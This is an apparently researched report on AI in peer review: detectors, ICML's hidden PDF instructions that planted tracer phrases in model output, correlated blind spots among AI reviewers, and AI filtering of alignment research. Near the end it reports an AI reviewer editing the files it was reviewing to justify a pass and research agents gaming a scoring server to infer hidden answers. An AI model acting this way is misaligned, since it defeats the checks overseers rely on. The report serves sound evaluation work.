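Many reviewers broke the rules, so these results understate the effect of a complete change in AI use. The policy still changed behaviour. Pangram, another commercial detector, classed about 59% of the sampled reviews as human-written when the organisers had moved the paper to the ban, and 37% when they hadn't. Each paper had nearly four reviews, so papers that stayed under the looser policy had on average almost one more review with some AI-written text.

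If each of those reviews had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as at ICLR 2024, the looser policy should have raised the acceptance rate by about 2.6 points. The observed rate was half a point lower, with a margin of error of about two points. This comparison is rough because the detector results come from a small sample and reviewers may have used AI differently at the two conferences. It still suggests that much of the ICLR difference came from which reviewers chose to use AI.

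### Reviewers who hand over the whole review

In late 2025, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR 2026. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), he asked for help on social media, and Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, responded. Pangram classed 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated.

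The company also ran its detector on reviews from 2022 to check its error rate. The detector didn't label any fully human review as fully AI-generated, and it labeled about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. False alarms about fully human reviews therefore can't explain the 21%.

It is harder to tell whether the AI or the reviewer supplied the judgement. Reviews from 2022 can't be used to test this, because reviewers didn't yet have ChatGPT to polish their text. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written when a language model had polished them. Some of the 21% may therefore be reviews in which a person formed the opinions and the AI reworded the text.

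ICML looked for more direct evidence by hiding instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers. The instructions told any language model given the PDF to include two specific phrases, chosen at random from about 170,000, in its answer. A review containing both phrases was almost certainly copied, at least in part, from the output of a model that had been given the PDF. The method misses reviewers who removed the phrases or whose model didn't follow the instructions. It also can't show how much of a review came from the model.

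After the review process had ended, 1,311 reviewers answered an anonymous survey about their use of AI. The different methods gave very different numbers:

| Conference and rule | Evidence | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, disclosure required | Pangram's detector | Text that appears fully AI-generated | 21% of reviews |
| ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Hidden phrases | Text from a model that had read the paper | 2.9% of reviews |
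| ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Survey | AI drafted an outline or part of the review | 16.2% of reviewers |
| ICML 2026, all use banned | Hidden phrases | Text from a model that had read the paper | 1.5% of reviews |
| ICML 2026, all use banned | Survey | Any use of a language model | 22.5% of reviewers |

The survey suggests that handing over part of a review is more common than copying all of it. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 40.7% had a language model check the paper's technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, which the rules prohibited. Some respondents said they had used AI more than they intended because of their workload. One admitted sometimes letting the model change the final judgement.

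Of the reviewers who had used a language model, 83.7% said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. But only 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their own reviews, so the rest had presumably submitted at least one that they weren't fully prepared to defend. The true shares may be lower, because the survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had caught breaking the ban, and reviewers who had won awards for their reviews were overrepresented.

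Of the 160 area chairs who responded, 75 had also used language models, most often to polish their writing or to combine the reviewers' opinions. A mistake at this stage could matter more than one in a single review, because the area chair's summary and recommendation draw on all the reviews.

### Ignoring correct comments

People can rely on AI too little as well as too much, and an acceptance rate can hide both problems. Suppose an AI makes ten comments, eight of them correct, and two reviewers each accept eight. The first accepts all the correct comments, while the second accepts both wrong ones and rejects two correct ones. Both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the second misjudged four comments and the first misjudged none.

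Studies of review bots show that developers reject or ignore many comments, but not how many of those comments were correct. Developers had some reason to be wary of the bots' code. Zhong and colleagues found that when developers adopted a suggestion from an AI agent, the code grew larger and more complex than when they adopted one from a human reviewer. This growth isn't always bad, since a necessary safety check also adds code.

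In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers kept almost every comment in the perfect reviews. But they had only about four comments to check and no constant stream of bot messages distracting them. Developers who have already dismissed dozens of false alarms may stop reading closely and miss the correct comments.

The evidence for under-reliance is even less direct for papers. Only 13.8% of committee members at AAAI-26 said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, but nobody knows how many should have changed it. About half of the reviewers in the ICML survey hadn't used a language model. Most of those who explained why cited the conference's policy, and about a fifth distrusted the models' ability to review.

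Reviewers who refuse AI help may miss serious errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. In King and Worthington's study, three former journal editors judged a small sample of ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. If AI reviews really are better than most human ones, a reviewer who has AI write a review might improve that review, but the conference would still lose an independent opinion. The ratings of Nature-family papers also suggest that a panel of only AI reviewers produces about half as many useful, distinct criticisms as an all-human panel.

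### Remedies

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers read the AI review only after finishing their own, but they didn't test this order. It should keep the AI's comments from narrowing what developers look for in their own review, but it won't save time, because they still do a full review and then have to check the AI's comments. AAAI has adopted the same order for its 2027 conference.

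The closest existing test is the ICLR 2025 trial, in which reviewers who got AI feedback after submitting their reviews left almost three-quarters of them unchanged. They might respond differently to a report of an error in a paper's proof. But the result suggests that showing AI comments after the review may lead people to ignore correct ones because they consider their work finished. A direct test would give reviewers the same AI comments, some of them deliberately wrong, either before or after they write their own reviews, and count how many of the wrong comments appear in the final versions.

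Among ICML reviewers randomly assigned a policy, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under a ban on AI use and 35% under a looser policy. The ban therefore reduced AI use but didn't come close to ending it. It had almost no effect on scores or decisions, and the experiment didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors or made fewer false claims.

Enforcement may also become harder. The conference rejected 497 papers written by reviewers caught by the hidden phrases, but several survey respondents said the method was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical essay on the episode, predicts that reviewers will check for such traps the following year and argues that an overloaded system leads people to pass work to AI. Many survey respondents wanted conferences to assign each reviewer fewer papers,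 which might reduce the temptation to use AI, but the experiment didn't vary workload.

Another option is to check the finished review. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for computational linguistics conferences, describes a tool for this in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*. The tool compares reviewers' comments with ten of the organisation's guidelines, including one against dismissing a method just because it is simple. Its developers found the results on 700 hand-labelled comments promising, and the organisation began a larger trial in May 2026. Such a tool could catch a poor argument whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it would miss a false claim about a proof, because that wouldn't break any of these guidelines.

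### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS designed an experiment that could provide much better evidence about how reviewers use AI. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions. One provides no assistance, and the other two let the reviewer talk to a language model on the conference's reviewing website, either freely or with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

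Because the assignment is made separately for each paper, the same person can review one paper with AI and another without it. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of AI from differences between reviewers, which the ICLR 2024 study couldn't do. The website logs everything reviewers type and every reply from the model. The researchers also collect the final reviews and survey responses, and they replace all identities with random codes. From these records, they could see whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model, and whether the reviewer changed it before submitting.

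However, the researchers won't be able to tell from the logs or the area chairs' assessments whether a criticism is correct. At ICML, area chairs gave higher ratings to longer reviews, and AI assistance tends to make reviews longer. To measure how often reviewers accept wrong comments, the researchers would also need experts to check a sample of the model's claims against the papers.

Both reviewers and authors must consent to take part, and people who know the conference is logging their conversations may be more careful than usual. A reviewer in the unassisted condition could also use an outside model, which the website can't record. NeurIPS had not published any results by early December 2026.

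## Whether AI reviewers share blind spots

If human reviewers don't reliably find the faults that one AI reviewer misses, a second AI reviewer might, provided it misses different ones. In tests with planted errors, different AI reviewers miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, but several reviewers together still find many more errors than one. Much less is known about whether AI reviewers tend to miss mistakes made by AI authors.

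### Joint misses

A joint miss is a fault that every reviewer in a group fails to report. If two reviewers miss faults independently at rates m₁ and m₂, they jointly miss a share m₁ × m₂ of the faults, so two reviewers that each miss 40% would jointly miss 16%. If they always missed the same faults, they would jointly miss 40%, and the second reviewer would catch nothing the first had missed. A joint-miss rate above m₁ × m₂ indicates a correlated blind spot.

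Litvak's test with 100 planted errors in psychology papers gives miss rates for nine configurations of general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They range from 29% to 64%, and their product is:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 ≈ 0.0005

Independent reviewers with these rates would jointly miss about 0.05 errors in 100. The pooled general-purpose models missed nine in 100. The pool may have had more than nine members, because Litvak also ran a few configurations without listing their scores. That would widen the gap, since a larger pool of independent reviewers should miss even fewer errors.

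#### Errors of unequal difficulty

Some of this gap would appear even if the models shared no weaknesses, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. Multiplying the overall rates for nine reviewers predicts that all nine would miss 0.03 of every 100 errors. But they would all miss about two, nearly all of them hard, even if their misses were independent within each half.

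Litvak's result fits an extreme version of shared blind spots. If nine of the errors were impossible for the models to find and their misses on the other 91 were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 9.01.

An error that no system caught may be just as hard for people to catch, or may not be an error at all, so it doesn't necessarily show a weakness of AI. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but didn't check all 100 by hand, and a harmless edit that every model rightly ignored would count as a joint miss. But Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about at least one of the seven omissions that no system caught.

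#### Repeated use of one model

The nine configurations came from only seven models, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each appear at two reasoning settings. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the reruns found no additional errors, so running a model again is not equivalent to adding another reviewer.

Different models from one company may also overlap heavily. Suppose each company's models found nothing beyond what its best model found. The test would then have had only three distinct reviewers, with miss rates of 29%, 40% and 58%. If their misses were independent, we would expect 6.7 joint misses, which is close to the nine observed, although the assumption about overlap is surely too strong.

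If the remaining errors are hard for every model, adding another model won't help, but if they remain because the pool has too little variety, a different kind of reviewer might find them. The two commercial services in the test did find two of the nine.

#### Why pooling still helps

Litvak concludes that models are surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they catch and that pooling them is a good way to find more. The best single configuration missed 29 errors, and the pool of all nine configurations missed nine. The configurations' misses could still be far from independent. Two independent reviewers as good as GPT-5.5 would both miss about 8 errors in 100 (0.29²), so the pool did about as well as two such reviewers.

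The fall from 29 to nine should therefore encourage someone deciding whether to run a second model. But nine models could still all miss the same fault, even if the product of their miss rates is tiny.

### Similar comments are not shared misses

AI reviewers of the Nature-family papers repeated one another's criticisms much more often than human reviewers did, but reviewers can report similar things without missing similar things. Two invented pairs of reviewers, each reading a paper with ten faults, illustrate this:

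| Faults each reviewer reports | Reported by both | Joint misses | Joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, with a different one missing | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One, and not the same one | 0 | 8 | 8.1 |

In both the top and bottom rows, the reviewers miss the same problems about as often as they would if their misses were independent. Those in the top row write almost identical reviews and together miss nothing, while those in the bottom row write reviews with nothing in common and miss nearly everything.

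*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei and colleagues, measures how similar whole reviews are. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same. Across 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The gap was larger when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review.

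Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers contained the words "how does the method handle", whereas no phrase of the human reviewers appeared in even 1%. A generic question makes reviews more alike but is little evidence of which faults the reviewer overlooked. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out across a panel while AI errors are correlated. They may be right, but they compared reviews without a list of known faults, so they can't show that the AI reviewers missed the same ones.

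### Agreement on planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues measured shared misses more directly, by checking whether pairs of review systems detected the same planted errors in astrophysics papers. They report a correlation, r, which is 0 if the detections are independent and 1 if the two systems find exactly the same errors. It converts into a joint-miss rate as follows:

joint-miss rate = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

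The correlations between six systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two of the six pooled models from three companies and counted an error as found if any of those models found it, so these figures compare ways of using models more than the models themselves.

Skepthical's misses and those of Claude Code with long instructions had a correlation of 0.27. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 11.5% of errors, or about 20. With the correlation, the figure is 17.5%, or about 31. Part of the correlation is due to differences in difficulty, since both systems did worst on citation errors. The differences in their detection rates between the four types of error would alone produce a correlation of about 0.12.

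For citation errors alone, the correlation between the two systems' misses was only about 0.04. About 40% of these errors would still get past both systems, because both were weak in this area, with one missing 53% and the other 73%.

The systems agreed somewhat more on which papers were difficult. Across ten systems, the correlation between their detection rates on individual papers averaged 0.39.

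#### Judges from the same company

The three language models that judged the reviews don't seem to have inflated the results of reviewers from their own companies. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this on eight systems that each used one company's models. The judge from the same company credited slightly fewer detections than the average of the other two judges, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning.

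The judges had an easy task, though, because each had a description of the planted error and only needed to check whether the review mentioned it. The test didn't cover the harder judgement of whether a comment on an unaltered paper was a false alarm, and it couldn't detect a preference that all three judges shared.

### Correlated errors in other tasks

Much larger studies have compared models on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time, but that is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too.

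Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. They built on an earlier measure:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

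Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, even though capable models fail mainly on harder questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors.

These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. Three 2026 papers report correlations between models' errors on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had models choose the better of two answers, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had small models estimate quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had three older models make forecasts.

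| Task | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Choosing the better answer | A frontier model and an open-weight model | 0.07 |
| Estimating quantities | Different small models | 0.59 |
| Estimating quantities | Repeated answers from one small model | 0.91 |
| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |

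A panel of n equally good reviewers whose errors have an average correlation r provides about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. By this formula, six frontier judges with an average error correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent reviewers, and 30 small models with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to about 1.7.

In the estimation study, asking the same model again gave nearly the same error, while asking a different model helped somewhat. Errors from different models still had a correlation of 0.59, which could come from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key.

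The forecasting figure can't be fairly compared with the lower range, 0.1–0.3, that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* quotes for people. The human range comes from earlier research, and an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so shared error depends partly on the questions asked. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

Choosing models from different companies seems to give only limited protection against shared errors. The frontier judges from different companies had about the same correlation as pairs of Gemini models (0.40), and small models from the same family were no more alike than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on another. Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one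 gave much more independent errors, but the weaker model also makes more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the most independent panel didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

Pairwise correlations also understate how often every model in a group fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each. An estimate based on the average pairwise correlation was far lower, even when the group included only one model per company. Either a few questions with wrong official answers or a few subjects that no model understands could explain the difference.

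None of these tasks is much like reviewing a paper. A judge choosing between two answers can respond in only two ways, while a reviewer has to decide where to look. Misses in open-ended review may therefore be less correlated. The range of 0.2 to 0.54 on planted errors is better evidence about reviewers than any figure in the table.

### When several people read one AI review

An AI's mistakes can also spread to human reviewers who would otherwise be independent. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in *Management Science*, models a journal that shows the same AI review to every human reviewer. Each reviewer's final assessment is a weighted average of their own opinion and the AI's, so the reviewers' errors become correlated.

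Suppose there are three reviewers, and that their own errors and the AI's are independent and equally large, with a variance of 1. The model then gives these results:

| Weight on the AI review | Error variance of one reviewer | Correlation between reviewers | Error variance of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
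| 75% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

If each reviewer gives the AI's judgment a weight of 25%, the AI acts as a fourth independent reviewer. At 50%, each reviewer is as accurate as possible, but the panel is no more accurate than it was without AI. An experiment that scored reviewers one at a time would still show an improvement.

The numbers are only an illustration. They leave out the time an AI review might save, which the paper's model includes. Neither the numbers nor the model accounts for any consistent bias in the AI. Nobody has measured how much weight reviewers at a real journal give to an AI review.

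### AI-written papers

An AI reviewer could be especially bad at checking work by a similar model, because it may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Suppose a model marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own, and both are wrong on the same 20 of 100 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, the marker approves 12 wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that when nine models judged written answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

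#### Scores for AI-assisted papers

At conferences, the first impression is that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classed a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of it. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale, were:

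| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave papers higher scores than other reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. After adjustment for subject area, this difference was still 0.376 points.

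The extra generosity mostly disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, it was 0.096 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers, the adjusted estimate was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient to weak papers in general, and weak papers are more often AI-assisted than strong ones. Of the papers that a separate human reviewer scored 3 or lower, 6.2% were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored strong papers hardly any higher.

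This probably explains most of the effect, but it doesn't rule out some favouritism. For papers of middling quality, one analysis still found reviews about half a point more generous to AI-assisted work. The comparison within papers found no significant effect for these papers, but it included only 66 AI-assisted papers scoring 5 and 65 scoring 6, too few to detect a modest preference.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. At ICLR 2025, its scores exceeded human reviewers' scores by 2.2 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.6 points for human-written ones. A reviewer that always gives a 6 or a 7 will exceed human scores by the most in whichever group has more weak papers, regardless of who wrote them. The difference between the groups disappeared among accepted papers.

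These results concern scores, so they don't show which errors reviewers miss. A reviewer could score both kinds of paper fairly and still overlook the mistakes that AI authors typically make. The detector also tests only who wrote the text, and humans may have done all the research behind an AI-assisted paper.

#### Scores after AI rewriting

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite papers without changing the experiments, giving the model each paper's source text and an AI review of it. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and AI reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

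Most of the edits were stylistic, such as adding "robust" or "typically". Most of the more substantive ones added new interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The AI reviewers therefore gave higher scores to papers that had, if anything, become less accurate. This looks like a blind spot, although the researchers didn't report how often the reviewers objected to the additions.

The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for rewritten papers more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with GPT models preferring text written by GPT models. But both rewriting models were GPT models. The GPT reviewers might also have raised their scores more for papers rewritten by Claude, which the study did not include.

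#### Errors written by a reviewer's own family

Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough check of whether models tend to miss errors written by a model from their own family, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the planted errors in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those in machine learning. If they do, Claude should do relatively badly in astrophysics and Gemini in machine learning. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5, which belongs to neither family, found 20 percentage points more of the errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. The difference was 19 points for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

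Claude therefore shows no sign of such a blind spot, and Gemini's six-point shortfall could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence about unintentional mistakes, since a model that plants an error on purpose can already tell that it is wrong.

### AI-written code

AI reviewers already check a large amount of AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 84% of those, at least one reviewer was the same product as the author, most often Copilot reviewing Copilot. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers counted only agents that left a recognisable signature.

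AI products didn't seem to review their own pull requests more leniently. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other AI products, and two of the other three reviewers with enough data showed a similar difference. However, a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the two groups of pull requests may have differed in size, programming language and project. More comments could also mean that the code had more faults or that the reviewer raised more false alarms.

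The data can't show whether the reviewers missed the authors' mistakes, because there is no list of the faults in these pull requests. The product names also don't identify the models used, since two products may run on the same model and one product may use several.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose inserting known bugs and security holes into realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the same model as the AI that wrote the code, a related model or an unrelated one. This would measure how often reviewers miss the same faults. Testing whether a reviewer shares the AI author's blind spots would require faults that the AI author made unintentionally. Researchers could collect these from AI-written code that developers later had to fix, much as Gushchin used past bug fixes to test Sashiko on the Linux kernel.

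## Filtering AI-generated alignment research

AI companies have started using AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In one Anthropic experiment, agents proposed 1,601 training methods. Checking them all at two hours each would take an expert more than a year and a half of full-time work, so AI reviewers would probably have to do some of the checking. No published study appears to have measured how many fatal flaws they would miss in such research. The closest evidence comes from a small test on one branch of the field and the checks Anthropic built into its own experiments.

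### What a program can check

A submission might contain experiments, code, proofs and conceptual arguments. One conceptual argument might be that a model which answers honestly in a test will also be honest when people rely on it. Programs can settle some parts of a submission but not others:

| Part of the submission | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | Rerun the code, then try new data | Whether the experiment measures what matters |
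| Code | Run it and compare it with the paper's description | Whether the method was a sensible choice |
| Proof | Translate it into a language that a proof checker can read | Whether the assumptions hold for real AI systems |
| Citation | Look up the cited work | How much weight that work deserves |
| Conceptual argument | Test it for contradictions | Whether it is right |

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in research on making AI more capable. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as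 honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave. A program can confirm what happened in such an experiment, but someone still has to judge what the result means for the model the developer wants to release.

### A queue of 1,000 papers

Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 papers, 200 of which have a fatal flaw (one that invalidates the main conclusion). An AI reviewer catches 75% of the flawed papers and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones. These numbers, and those for the second reviewer below, are illustrative.

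The reviewer stops 150 flawed papers and 80 sound ones, or 230 in total. It passes 770, of which 50 are flawed. A second reviewer then checks those 770. If it also catches 75% of the flawed papers it sees, about 12 get through. If it shares the first reviewer's blind spots and catches only 30% of them, 35 get through. The table assumes that either second reviewer would also stop 10% of the sound papers that reach it:

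| Review | Papers passed | Flawed papers among them | Sound papers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0 |
| One reviewer | 770 | 50 (6.5%) | 80 |
| Two reviewers with independent misses | About 660 | About 12 (1.9%) | 152 |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots | 683 | 35 (5.1%) | 152 |

The second reviewer that shares the first's blind spots removes as many sound papers as the independent one but far fewer flawed ones. Its 30% catch rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between the two reviewers' misses. Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 on planted errors, which would leave between 20 and 33 flawed papers.

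The share of flawed papers matters too. If only 50 of the 1,000 were flawed, the first reviewer would stop about 133 papers, 95 of them sound. If agents produced ten times as many papers with the original share of flawed ones, 500 flawed papers would get past the first reviewer.

Because AI reviewers criticise almost every paper, a false-stop rate of 10% would require the reviewer to judge how serious each fault is.

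### AI review of interpretability research

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It covers 20 projects by an AI agent and 10 by people, all in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. An AI reviewer running on Claude Code went through a checklist for each project. It compared the report with the plan and the code, reran the experiments, and tested whether the findings held for new data or another model.

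Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. The AI reviewer caught 67 of these (77%) and reported another 51 that the experts hadn't. If all 51 were real, the AI reviewer found 86% of the 138 known failures and the experts found 63%. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the AI usually took less than half an hour on each AI-made project.

Some of the errors the AI reviewer found would matter to anyone relying on the research. In one project, an agent tried to identify the parts of a model that handle a grammatical task. The agent reported that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although the parts it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. In another project, where the human expert found nothing wrong, an agent had computed a score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. But an expert also caught an error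 that the AI reviewer missed, a claim about several language tasks that was based on a figure from just one of them.

The 77% can't replace the illustrative 75% in the queue. Most of the 87 failures weren't fatal, and over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on whether others could reproduce the work. Only one expert assessed each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The three experts had also helped build the AI reviewer. They rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they rated only one of its three runs, whereas the researchers counted a failure if any run reported it. Some of the 51 extra failures may therefore be false alarms, and others were probably trivial. For instance, the AI reviewer often objected to repeated code that the experts thought was fine.

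The AI reviewer agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items when it could run the code. When it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, and it marked too many items as failed. An AI reviewer that only reads papers might therefore filter out many sound ones.

An AI reviewer that can run code can also edit it. In early runs by Bai and colleagues, the reviewer sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so they had to restrict its access to them.

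### The Agents4Science conference

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI reviewers to filter papers that were required to have an AI system as first author. The papers covered many sciences, so the results apply to alignment research only by analogy. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every submission from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

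The three AI reviewers had very different standards:

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, top 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper could reach the human experts with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. If Gemini scored the 79 papers above the experts nearly every time, the experts' average can't have been much higher than 3.3, well below the 4 that the papers had needed to pass. Selection alone would produce part of this gap, because choosing the papers with the highest AI scores favours papers that the AI reviewers happened to overrate.

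In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless". The human expert thought the authors either hadn't finished the experiments on all three datasets or had reported only the positive results. All three AI reviewers did notice that one paper's abstract didn't match its content, including conflicting claims about which gene was the best indicator of a disease's course. In another review, an AI found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

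A separate program searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one reference in about 56% of the papers. Some flagged references may have been genuine, as happened at ICLR, but the authors complained that their AI systems had invented many.

The conference doesn't provide either rate in the queue calculation. No human expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers screened out, so nobody knows how many were sound. The experts did read the papers that passed, but Bianchi, Queen and colleagues don't report how many fatal flaws the experts found. Sending the experts even 30 of the screened-out papers, chosen at random, would have given a rough estimate of the false-stop rate.

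### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic avoided much of the difficulty of judging papers by giving its agents problems with measurable outcomes. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. This resembles the problem people face when supervising an AI more capable than they are.

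The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the method − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes three quarters of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

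The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. They still found shortcuts that none of the researchers had foreseen. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

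An AI reviewer that reran these experiments would have got the same inflated scores. Some of the shortcuts worked even on test questions that differed from the training questions, a separation that researchers often treat as a safeguard. Wen and colleagues learned more by testing two of the methods on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When they tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they implemented the method poorly.

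#### AI reviewers inside the experiment

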